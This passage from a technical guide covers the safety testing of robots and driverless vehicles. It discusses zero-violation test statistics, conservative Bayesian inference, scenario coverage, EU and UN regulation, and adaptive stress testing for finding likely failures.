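Testers can check the results of a zero-violation test as they arrive and stop at the first violation, because the robot has then failed. They can also stop early if there have been no violations, as long as they claim only the weaker bound that the completed runs support.

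If testers extend a test after a violation, they modestly raise the chance of passing a robot at the limit and can no longer claim 95% confidence at the original bound. Suppose the robot commits one violation in the 29,956-run test, which allows none, and the testers decide to continue to 47,400 runs because a test of that length allows one. Each test alone has a 5% chance of passing a robot at the limit, but a robot that gets both chances passes about 7.6% of the time. A further extension to 63,000 runs, with two violations allowed, raises this to about 9.4%.

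Restarting the test after each failure is worse. Suppose the developers respond to each failure with a change that doesn't affect the violation rate, then repeat the test from the beginning. A robot whose violation rate is at the limit has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests. Anyone who sees only the successful test can't tell how many failed before it, so testers should record every attempt.

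If the change does affect the robot's behaviour, the old runs are evidence about a different system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount, and that testing can give confidence in a fix only if the system runs for a long time without a failure. The gains from fixing also diminish because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. In one command-and-control system, the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

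### Rates too low to test

These calculations led several researchers to conclude that testing alone can't support the claims people make about the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a flight computer that must have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. One copy under test would take about 1.14 million years to fail for the first time. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut that to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers rarely have more than ten.

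Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from how fast debugging improves a program. They fitted a trend to an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required failure rate after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

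Redundancy may reduce failures, but by less than it would if failures were independent, because people tend to make mistakes on the same hard inputs. If three teams write the same program separately, the computer takes a majority vote, and each version fails independently once in a million executions, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Engineers also can't practically confirm by testing that joint failures are very rare. If they occurred once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none.

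Systems that act rarely and that testers can run quickly are an exception. If a computer handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that testing would take 16 days instead of a million years. They caution that slow systems usually need longer for each input, and a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the argument to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

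The required mileage depends on the type of event counted. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives only about 3.9 million miles. The required mileage also depends on the accuracy of the human benchmark. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles but estimate the true figure at 382. Because human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported, a driverless car that records every collision, however minor, will look worse than it is when compared with the reported human rate.

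Mid-air collisions between jets are far too rare for testing to confirm their rate. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports about one collision per 650 million flight hours for passenger and cargo jets, which fly more than 75 million hours a year in total. By the 3/n formula, the world's jets would have to fly for about 26 years without a collision to show that the rate is below one per 650 million hours.

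Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. They asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after a system has run for t₀ hours without a failure. On their assumptions, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t + t₀).

After 1,000 clean hours, a system has a 50% chance of running cleanly for another 1,000. It must first run cleanly for a billion hours to have a 50% chance of doing so for another billion.

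None of these results sets a universal limit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that people cited their earlier work for fixed limits it never contained. What testers can show depends on the system, which may be a few lines of protection software or a national air traffic control network. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the main doubt had shifted from the number of runs to whether the test equipment and the violation detector could be trusted.

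### Adding earlier evidence

A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only a car's clean mileage. Developers always take precautions that justify some confidence in a car before it reaches the road. Bayesian statistics can include that confidence in a prior, which describes the assessor's beliefs about the violation rate before the test. The assessor then uses the test results to update those beliefs.

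When the data contain few or no violations, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few people can justify a complete one. An assessor may be able to justify 80% confidence that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000, but not a full probability distribution over all possible rates. Choosing a distribution for convenience adds unsupported assumptions.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by asking the assessor for only a few such statements. Infinitely many priors fit them, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to records that contain failures and applied it to Kalra and Paddock's problem.

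In one example, a company aims to make its cars a hundred times safer than human drivers, and before road testing it is 90% confident that it has succeeded. It wants to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. When the record is clean, the least favourable prior assigns 90% probability to the cars only just meeting the target and 10% to their being very slightly worse than human drivers. Of all unacceptable cars, those that are only very slightly worse are the most likely to produce a clean record.

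The company starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the cars are good. To reach 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, the clean miles have to multiply those odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. After 69 million miles, the chance of a clean record is 99% for cars that just meet the target and 47% for cars that match human drivers. The ratio of these chances is 2.1, so 69 million miles are enough, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure.

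A company that began with 10% confidence would have to multiply its odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. After one death, the confident company needs 3.88 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, while an assessor who starts by treating all rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion. The company needs more because a death raises the required mileage more under its conservative method.

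The same method works for the robot. If its makers want to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 and are already 90% confident that it is below 1 in a million, they need about 7,500 clean runs. At 50% prior confidence they need about 29,700, almost the same as in the classical test, and at 10% about 51,900.

### Where the prior comes from

The obvious objection is that the company's 95% confidence depends heavily on its prior, which is what it believed before the cars drove those miles. Cars that only match human drivers would have almost an even chance of completing 69 million miles without a death, so without the prior those miles support the claim with only 53% confidence.

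In a more extreme example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer concludes after 1,000 clean hours that a system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. Under one prior that gives this result, the observer already put the chance at 46% before the test, so the 1,000 hours raised it by only four percentage points.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that prior confidence could come from simulation, from proofs about simple safety subsystems, and from how often similar systems with similar proofs turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Such a track record is hard to build. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, a company needs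 eight earlier designs that all met the target. If the target is a car a hundred times safer than human drivers, it would take about 27.5 billion clean miles of driving to confirm that one design met it.

Strong claims are easier to support for simple safety subsystems, such as the small rule-based monitors used in runtime assurance, because engineers may be able to justify high confidence in them before testing begins. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* distinguishes protection software, which may be free of faults, from driving software, which cannot be because it relies on imperfect learned components.

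Zhao and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars. Their method is more useful for modest claims. For a vehicle that inspects offshore rigs, they consider a limit of one failure per 1,000 miles and assume 90% prior confidence in a rate ten times lower. Fewer than 1,000 clean miles are then enough to support the claim, compared with about 3,000 under the classical formula. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method could make testing feasible if confidence is already fairly high.

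Salako and Muhammad also found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be conservative, if the log doesn't distinguish between types of error. In another of their examples, a car's monitor makes 50,000 decisions, twice intervenes needlessly and twice fails to intervene when it should. A coarse log might record only that there were four errors. To avoid this problem, testers need to arrange before the runs begin for the log to record the type of each error.

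## Building the scenario set and measuring what it covers

The makers of the warehouse robot can test it in the cold store only if someone remembers that the warehouse has one. Scenario-based testing, the usual approach in the car industry, works through such conditions systematically. Engineers describe the operating domain, collect scenarios from it, set exact values for each one, run them and judge the results. They also measure coverage, which is the share of a defined set of conditions that the tests have exercised.

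### Describing the operating domain

A description of the operating domain lists attributes, such as road type, rain and light, and the values of each that the system must handle. The warehouse team might list floor condition (dry, wet or icy), light, aisle width and what people do there (walk, run, crouch or stand on ladders).

Car makers can start from existing lists. ISO 34503, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), classifies the attributes of a driving domain. ISO 34504 supplies matching tags, short labels that engineers attach to scenarios. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) describes both lists as useful for checking whether a set of scenarios is broad enough.

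The right level of detail for the list is a matter of judgement. In May 2026, UN experts drafting rules for driverless cars considered a proposal to count animals as road users. Some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, according to session reports in *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks regulations. The experts left the question for their next meeting.

A system may also meet conditions outside the domain its makers designed it for. The robot can still enter a cold store even if the description excludes them. As de Gelder and colleagues point out, a car has to be safe in the conditions it actually encounters, and there is no settled way yet to measure how well the described domain matches them.

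### Collecting the scenarios

Hazard analysis supplies scenarios that may never have happened, such as a robot braking so sharply that its load falls on someone. Recorded driving shows what happens on real roads and how often, but it contains few dangerous moments. Accident databases are a better source of these, but nearly all the accidents involve human drivers, so they reveal little about mistakes that only a machine would make. Traffic law and vehicle regulations add situations that the authorities want tested.

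Most scenario databases cover one region or country and have their own format. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) describe a common interface, built by the European research project SUNRISE, that lets engineers search several databases at once. They also advise testers to include common scenarios as well as difficult ones, because difficult cases alone don't show how the car performs across its domain.

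The EU's approval rule for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, divides scenarios into three groups. Nominal scenarios are foreseeable, non-critical encounters with other traffic. Critical scenarios include very unlikely events and conditions that expose a weakness in the system, such as low sun glaring into a camera. In failure scenarios, part of the vehicle or its driving system has failed. Manufacturers must describe how they selected scenarios from each group.

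### One cut-in at three levels of detail

Engineers describe a scenario at three levels of detail. A functional scenario uses only words, such as "a car in the next lane moves into the gap ahead of the tested car, which stays in its lane." Experts can discuss this description without arguing about numbers, but they can't run it as a test. A logical scenario gives each parameter a range, and a concrete scenario fixes every parameter at one value.

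| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario A | Concrete scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the tested car | 80 to 130 km/h | 108 km/h | 108 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 60 to 120 km/h | 72 km/h | 72 km/h |
| Gap when the other car crosses the lane marking | 5 to 60 m | 25 m | 8 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2 to 6 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| Road surface | Dry or wet | Dry | Dry |

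In both concrete scenarios, the tested car approaches the other car at 36 km/h, or 10 m/s. Suppose it starts to brake half a second after the other car crosses the marking. In scenario A, the gap has shrunk to 20 m by then, and the car must lose 10 m/s of speed within that distance:

deceleration = 10² / (2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s².

This is ordinary braking. In scenario B only 3 m remain, so the car would need to brake at about 17 m/s², far harder than an ordinary car can on a dry road.

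A crash in scenario B therefore looks unavoidable, and failing the car for it might be what *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* calls a false rejection. The paper criticises test methods that create extreme situations without first checking what the vehicle can physically do.

But the other car takes four seconds to change lanes and begins to drift before it reaches the lane marking. If the tested car responds to the drift one second earlier, it has 13 m left when it starts to brake and needs to brake at only 3.8 m/s². The verdict on scenario B therefore depends on how observant the testers' reference driver is.

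The ranges in the logical scenario also need a justification. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review of ways to measure scenarios, describes one approach, in which engineers fit a probability distribution to recorded cut-ins and treat the range that contains 99% of them as reasonably foreseeable.

The remaining 1% can include many cut-ins. De Gelder and colleagues counted 2,992 cut-ins in recordings of just over 40,000 km of driving on German motorways, or about one every 13 km. At that rate, a fleet driving a million kilometres a day would meet about 75,000 cut-ins, and about 750 of them would fall outside the range. Many of those would be extreme in a harmless way, such as a very large gap, but some would be the most dangerous cut-ins of the day.

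Engineers can choose concrete values within the ranges by spacing them evenly, drawing them in the proportions found in real use, or using a program to search for the worst ones.

### Simulation, track and road

If each of the four numerical parameters takes ten values and the road is either dry or wet, the cut-in has 20,000 concrete versions. Running them all on a test track, at ten minutes each, would take 139 days of driving day and night. A hundred computers that each simulate one run per minute would finish in under three and a half hours.

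Simulation is also safer for scenarios that are likely to end in a crash. The team might simulate all 20,000 cut-ins and repeat 30 of them on a track with a soft dummy car, partly to check that the simulation matches reality. Ordinary cut-ins happen often enough on public roads that nobody needs to stage them there.

The testers then apply the violation detector to every run and enter the verdicts in a table for each requirement. Op den Camp and de Gelder call this table a test matrix and recommend that manufacturers also explain how they compiled it. The matrix shows directly where the car passed or failed a specific rule, such as a minimum following distance. If the rule is general, such as a ban on foreseeable and preventable collisions, the manufacturer must also argue which collisions were foreseeable and which a competent driver could have prevented.

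### What coverage counts

A useful coverage measure must be a percentage, and 100% must be achievable in practice. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae proposed these conditions in 2015, as de Gelder and colleagues recount. The number of kilometres driven does not meet them because it has no upper limit, and neither does the number of failures found, because nobody knows how many there are to find.

To calculate a percentage, testers first have to decide what counts as 100%. For motorway driving they could choose any of the following sets.

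| Set to cover | Full coverage | What the tests can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Domain attributes | At least one run for each listed kind of weather, light and road | Cut-ins in the rain, if every wet run was on an empty road |
| Scenario categories | At least one cut-in, one overtake, one merge and so on | Short gaps, if every cut-in left 50 m |
| Parameter ranges | At least one run in every band of every range | Short gaps at high closing speeds |
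| Combinations of values | At least one run for every combination of bands | Anything that is not a parameter |

The choice can greatly change the reported coverage. Suppose the testers divide each of the cut-in's four numerical ranges into ten bands. If each run uses a new band of each parameter, ten runs cover 100% of the individual bands but only 0.1% of the 10,000 combinations of bands. At least one published method considers the parameters individually, according to *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, and so ignores combinations.

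Low coverage can also be harmless when the missing conditions cannot occur, such as the review's example of rain inside a tunnel. Testers can remove such conditions from the total, but they should record each removal and the reason for it. Otherwise, they could easily raise the coverage figure by declaring untested conditions impossible.

### Covering every pair

Testers can rarely run every combination of conditions, but covering every pair of values takes far fewer runs. Suppose they are testing a car in rain, darkness and worn lane markings, each either present or absent. There are eight combinations, but four runs can cover every pair of values.

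| Run | Rain | Darkness | Worn markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. If the car fails whenever it is dark and the markings are worn, run 2 will reveal it. But no run combines rain, darkness and worn markings, so these runs will miss a failure that occurs only when all three are present.

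The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with four values each have 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations. The ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720. Each run covers 45 of these, so the testers need at least 720/45 = 16 runs. Sixteen would be enough only if no combination of two values appeared twice, which is impossible with more than five such factors. In practice they need a few dozen runs.

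Thirty runs out of a million combinations leave large gaps. Any three of the ten factors have 64 combinations of values, and 30 runs can include at most 30 of them. Covering all 64 for every choice of three factors takes at least 64 runs, and usually many more.

One run per pair is also too few if the car's behaviour varies from run to run. If the car commits a violation in 10% of runs with a given pair of values, the testers need 29 runs with that pair to have a 95% chance of seeing a violation.

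### Coverage in recorded motorway traffic

De Gelder and colleagues tested their coverage measures on highD, the same recordings in which they had counted the cut-ins. The data set consists of drone footage of traffic at six places on German motorways. The team treated each of more than 100,000 vehicles in turn as the tested car and assumed that it could see everything within 100 m.

A program then searched for ten categories of scenario, including cut-ins, overtaking and merging into an occupied lane, and found more than 200,000 examples. The team also used 18 tags to describe the surrounding vehicles, for instance whether any of them was a truck, was alongside in the left lane, or was more than 5 m/s slower than the tested car.

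Their first measure asks whether the database has at least n examples of every tag in every category. If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, then

coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories),

where the sum runs over all tags and categories. The minimum prevents a surplus in one place from hiding a shortage elsewhere. Even 100,000 examples of following a car cannot make up for a missing cut-in.

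Coverage was 100% with n = 10 and, calculated from the published counts, about 97% with n = 100. Of the 180 combinations of tag and category, nine have fewer than 100 examples. Eight of those nine are in the two categories in which the tested car itself changes lanes, which an engineer could not tell from the 97% alone. The rarest combination, with 12 examples, is a lane change in front of another vehicle while some vehicle nearby moves to the right.

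The team also measured how much of the recorded traffic the ten categories described. About 75% of all moments belonged to at least one scenario. In the rest, the tested car had no other vehicle near it, or none doing anything on the list. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would have raised the figure to 100%. Replacing the whole list with "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would have done the same, but testers would learn almost nothing from those two categories.

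Coverage of nearby vehicles depended on the area the team considered. Every vehicle within 10 m ahead in the same lane played a main part in some scenario, but the share fell substantially when the team included neighbouring lanes. None of the ten categories gave a main part to a vehicle two lanes away, although such a vehicle could collide with the tested car if both moved into the empty lane between them.

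These figures describe a database, and no driverless car was involved, so 100% means only that engineers have recorded examples from which to build tests. De Gelder and colleagues do not settle how much coverage is enough.

*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, a 2025 review with no new data, lists coverage as one of six properties of scenarios. The others are completeness (whether a description contains all the necessary detail), criticality (how close the situation is to a crash), diversity, exposure (how often the situation occurs) and complexity. The review explains that no single score can replace all six, because adding rare cases makes a set more diverse but less representative of normal traffic, and the most critical scenarios are often the least frequent. Testers who want to support both a list claim and a rate claim may therefore need two sets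 of scenarios.

### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 34502 sets out a process for scenario-based safety evaluation and, according to the review, groups risks by whether they arise in perception, planning or control. ISO 34505, published in 2025, covers how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases.

The UN's New Assessment/Test Method combines simulation, track tests and road tests with an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of cars in service. It specifies which kinds of evidence manufacturers should gather, but Op den Camp and de Gelder point out that the UN working party does not provide the methods and tools to gather it.

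The EU rule requires a driverless vehicle to be free of "unreasonable risk", which the European Commission defines as a higher overall risk than that of a human-driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This definition limits total risk rather than prohibiting any particular behaviour.

The EU now has a more specific list for valet parking, in which a car parks itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) names eight places where testers must put an object in the car's path, if the car park has them. They include the far side of a curve, the top of a downward ramp and the flat area just beyond it. The car must stop before the object and drive on once the testers have removed it, so a car that does not move will fail.

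The choice of object is a weak point. The European Commission defines the "smallest relevant object" as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies its size. If the sensors miss a crawling child, the manufacturer could specify something taller, and the eight tests would not reveal the problem. A separate clause does require the car to avoid all collisions with road users in its path. The approval authority also sets the pass criteria and can demand further scenarios from the operating domain, so it may be up to the authority whether anybody tests with a child-sized dummy.

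Worldwide rules on automated driving are close but only partly in place. The UN now has two parallel texts with the same technical requirements. Countries established one of them, the Global Technical Regulation, by consensus vote on 24 June 2026, with Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstaining, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Countries that want to apply it still have to write it into their own law.

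The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, belongs to a treaty under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and it is still a draft in late 2026. In its official notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gives the treaty's members six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. In June, UN News had expected the new rules to enter into force in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

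Under the new rules, manufacturers must show that their cars drive at least as well as a competent human, keep an audited safety management system, prove that their test environments are credible, and monitor the cars in use. The rules leave much of the detail on coverage to a guidance document, which its drafters planned to submit in September 2026. In a proposal for that document, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the European Commission suggests judging coverage by the operating environment, the behaviours the car must master, the scenario categories and the rules of the road. According to a footnote, none of these is enough by itself.

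### The attribute nobody listed

Every coverage figure depends on a list that somebody wrote. None of the 18 tags in the motorway study concerns weather, light or the road surface, so the database could reach 100% without a single wet road. That omission is easy to see, but others are not. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* gives the example of a car whose response depends on the colour of the vehicle in front. A scenario description without colour is then incomplete, but leaving it out doesn't change the coverage figure. Engineers might not think of colour until the car has reacted badly to it, much like the vision component that had learned to respond to a shade of red instead of to stop signs.

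Coverage can mislead even for attributes on the list. Suppose a car passes a cut-in test in which the gap starts at 25 m and shrinks to 22 m and then 20 m. We would expect the car to also pass a test that starts from its exact position and speed at the 20 m point. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* calls this property determinacy and argues that coverage criteria assume it. Most of the eight autopilots it examined lacked either determinacy or the consistency between hard and easy cases that testers also rely on. Passing a test in one part of a range is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the range.

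According to the same paper, many test methods give no accurate estimate of how valid their results are. A report of 98% coverage and 12 crashes is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the crashes were avoidable and how many of the crash-free runs challenged the car.

One way testers can look for scenarios missing from their list is to plot a discovery curve, which shows how many types of scenario they have found as the recorded distance grows. If the curve flattens, new types have become rare. But nobody knows the total number of types, so testers can't use the curve to calculate what percentage they have found.

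They can, however, estimate how often they will meet something new. According to a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next encounter belongs to an unseen type is roughly

types seen exactly once / total number of encounters.

If 10,000 recorded encounters include 30 types that occurred only once, the chance that the next encounter will be of an unseen type is about 0.3%. The estimate assumes that the recordings resemble real use, and it does not measure how dangerous the unseen types are. It also counts only differences that the classification recognises. If the engineers file red and blue cars under the same type, the estimate will not reflect differences in colour, however much driving they record.

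Held-out scenarios are a more direct check. People who did not develop the system write or record them, and the developers don't see them before the test. If a car has no violations in 500 familiar scenarios but commits six in 100 held-out ones, the original set has missed something. If none of the 100 produces a violation, the 3/n formula gives an upper bound of about 3% on the share of such scenarios that would. The developers will want to study any failures, but the scenarios they study no longer count as held out.

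Under draft UN guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors could change the initial conditions, parameter ranges or environment of the manufacturer's scenarios to check whether the evidence is representative. These changes can include conditions at the edge of the operating domain or outside it. But assessors who work from the same list of attributes as the manufacturer may overlook the same things.

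Testers can reduce that risk by varying details they believe are irrelevant. On a track, they can change the colour of the dummy car, the clothes on the dummy pedestrian and the objects beside the road between runs, and may discover that a detail such as colour matters even though they didn't suspect it. A simulator can vary only what its programmers have modelled, so road tests remain useful even when simulated runs outnumber them thousands to one.

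Once the cars are in service, manufacturers can search the recordings for situations unlike any in the database and check whether known ones occur as often as expected. By then the public is already exposed to whatever the tests missed. If the cars record only the tags that engineers chose in advance, any attribute the engineers left out will be missing from the recordings too, so manufacturers also need to keep some raw sensor data.

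## Searching for violations: stress testing and rare-event estimates

Testers could simulate all 20,000 versions of the cut-in because the versions differed in only five values. In real traffic, the other car can also speed up, slow down or swerve at any moment, and the sensor errors change just as often. The number of possible runs then grows exponentially with the length of the run, so testers need a program that chooses which ones to simulate.

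What the program should look for depends on the aim of the search. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three aims. Falsification means finding any run that breaks the rule, most-likely-failure analysis means finding the most probable such run, and failure probability estimation means working out how often the system will break the rule.

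Finding violations is a different task from estimating how often they occur, though people often confuse the two. The number of violations a search finds does not show how often they would occur in real use. An estimate of that rate can look precise even if the runs behind it missed one of the ways the system fails.

### Lowering the margin

Falsification programs usually work with the signed margin, which is positive if the system kept the rule and negative if it broke it. An optimiser changes the conditions of a run and continues in whichever direction lowers the margin.

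Take the warehouse robot that must stay 2 m from people. It travels at 1 m/s and needs 0.55 m to stop, which takes 0.8 seconds. If a person appears D metres ahead and walks towards it at v metres per second, the margin is

margin = D − 0.8v − 2.55.

The optimiser doesn't have this formula and sees only the margin after each simulated run. It might proceed like this:

| Run | Distance at which the person appears | Walking speed | Margin |
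|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 m | 1.0 m/s | +1.65 m |
| 2 | 4.0 m | 1.0 m/s | +0.65 m |
| 3 | 4.0 m | 1.5 m/s | +0.25 m |
| 4 | 3.5 m | 1.5 m/s | −0.25 m |

Four runs are enough here because the margin falls steadily. On a real system it may fall, rise and fall again, and an optimiser that only ever lowers the margin will get stuck in the first dip. Some methods, such as simulated annealing, therefore occasionally accept a step that raises it. The margin is little help to any method if a violation comes without warning. For example, if the robot's camera fails only when the sun is at one angle, the margin looks normal at every other angle.

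The optimiser also does not favour realistic conditions, so it will make the person sprint at the robot if the testers allow that speed. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that in many domains a search can almost always reach a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into our lane too late for any driver to avoid it. Failing a system because of such a scenario is the kind of false rejection that *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* warns about. Limits on each parameter help, but a series of disturbances can be extremely unlikely even if each one is within its limits.

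### Rewarding likely violations

Adaptive stress testing deals with this by looking for the most likely violation. The testers supply a model of how probable each disturbance is in real use. A learning program then chooses the disturbances step by step, while the system under test responds as it normally would. As Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, set it out, the reward at each step depends on what has happened:

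- 0 if the run has reached a violation
- −α − β × d if the run has ended without one
- log p(a) at every other step.

Here a is the disturbance the learning program has just chosen, and p(a) is its probability under the testers' model. The distance d measures how far the run ended from a violation. The testers set α and β to large numbers so that even an improbable violation scores better than a run without one. The optional β term helps guide the program toward violations before it has found any.

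The reward uses logarithms because the sum of the logs of probabilities is the log of their product. If the disturbances are independent, the total reward of a run that ends in a violation is the log of the probability of its series of disturbances. The run with the highest total is therefore the most likely violation.

In one of Koren and colleagues' examples, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 11.2 m/s from 35 m away, and a pedestrian starts 2 m from the road and walks at 1 m/s. Their learning program controls both the pedestrian and the sensor errors. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that it controls only the sensor errors, that the pedestrian reaches the road after two seconds, and that the car brakes at 7 m/s² as soon as its sensor shows somebody in the road. Every half second, the sensor gives the pedestrian's correct position with probability 0.99 or a position 2 m too far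 back with probability 0.01.

If the program adds no errors, the car brakes after two seconds and stops about 3.6 m short of the crossing. With Koren and colleagues' values of 100,000 for α and 10,000 for β, the episode scores about −136,000.

In another episode, the program adds no errors for the first two seconds, and each of these four steps contributes log 0.99, or −0.01, to the episode's log-probability. The pedestrian then steps into the road when the car is 12.6 m from the crossing. The program shifts the pedestrian's reported position back by 2 m, onto the pavement, so the car's software does not brake. This step contributes log 0.01, or −4.61. The program does the same half a second later. At three seconds the sensor is correct again, but the car is only 1.4 m from the crossing and hits the pedestrian. The total is −9.26, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 10,500.

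The learning program now makes such choices more often and varies them. Eventually it may try the error at two seconds alone, which is enough to cause a collision because the car then starts braking with 7 m left and needs 9 m to stop. That episode scores −4.67, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 106. The developers now know that one badly timed error can cause a collision, which is far more useful than knowing that seven errors in a row can.

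Koren and colleagues argue that the probability of the most likely violation is an upper limit on the probability of each of the others. It does not limit their combined probability, because a thousand different violations with a probability of one in a million each add up to one in a thousand. The limit also holds only if the program has found the most likely violation. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the program can settle on one solution and miss a better one, and that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario.

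### Near mid-air collisions

Researchers first used adaptive stress testing on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an imminent collision and tells them how to avoid it, for example by descending at 1,500 feet per minute. Its predecessor, TCAS, follows a large set of if-then rules. Katz and colleagues explain that small changes to these rules can have effects that are hard to predict. The developers of ACAS X instead derived its instructions from a probabilistic model of how encounters unfold, balancing safety against needless alerts.

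Lee and colleagues obtained prototypes of the system from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was still developing it. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The simulated encounters involved two or three aircraft.

The simulator contained models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, and the search could not read or set everything inside them. Lee and colleagues had the search choose random seeds instead. A simulator takes its chance events from a number generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. By picking a seed at each time step, the search controlled all the chance events at once without needing a description of them. It could also replay any encounter exactly.

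The team chose the seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, which treats each series of choices as a path through a branching tree. The search returns most often to branches that have led to high rewards, but adds a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. Because there are far too many seeds to try all of them, it also limits how quickly it adds new branches. Otherwise it would rarely visit a branch twice and could not identify the promising ones.

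The search found various near mid-air collisions. In an example that Koren and colleagues reproduce, two aircraft have to cross paths, and the pilots' responses to ACAS X lead to the near collision. The estimated likelihood of such an encounter depends on the pilot model, so if the model makes slow responses too common, the search will rank the wrong encounters as most likely. Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the developers, who could use them to improve the system and assess its risks. ACAS X later became an international standard.

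The team also looked for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. They ran the two systems in parallel simulators and rewarded the search when the outcomes differed. Both systems may fail in an encounter that no system could resolve, so a failure of ACAS X alone is stronger evidence that the developers made something worse in the new system.

Sitorus and colleagues have since applied the method to ships. Their learning program steers several ships towards another that has a collision-avoidance system. They report that a program trained against one version of that system can be made effective against another version.

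### Likely and unlikely collisions of a commercial truck

Most demonstrations on road vehicles have used simple driving software, but Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a commercial driverless truck in simulation. Another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the search adds errors to that vehicle's perceived position. The errors follow a bell curve that widens with distance. At 50 m, the standard deviation along the road is 2 m.

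In 2,000 runs with errors drawn at random from this curve, the truck never hit the other vehicle. A standard academic driving model crashed in 40% of its random runs. The team then trained two search programs for 1,000 runs each and evaluated each in another 300. The program that used adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of its evaluation runs. The other program used a diffusion model, a type of generative model, which the team repeatedly retrained on the most dangerous 30% of its error patterns. This program caused nine collisions in its 300 evaluation runs.

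The diffusion model, with its nine collisions, arguably gave the more useful result. The average log-probability of its collisions was −1,491, compared with −2,870 for adaptive stress testing. Taken at face value, the error model makes a typical collision from adaptive stress testing about 10^599 times less likely than a typical one from the diffusion model. Adaptive stress testing is meant to find the most likely failure, but the failures it found were far less likely than that. It had also settled on one pattern of errors and small variations of it. Warner and colleagues noticed that it often shifted the other vehicle needlessly to the right before the leftward shift that caused the crash.

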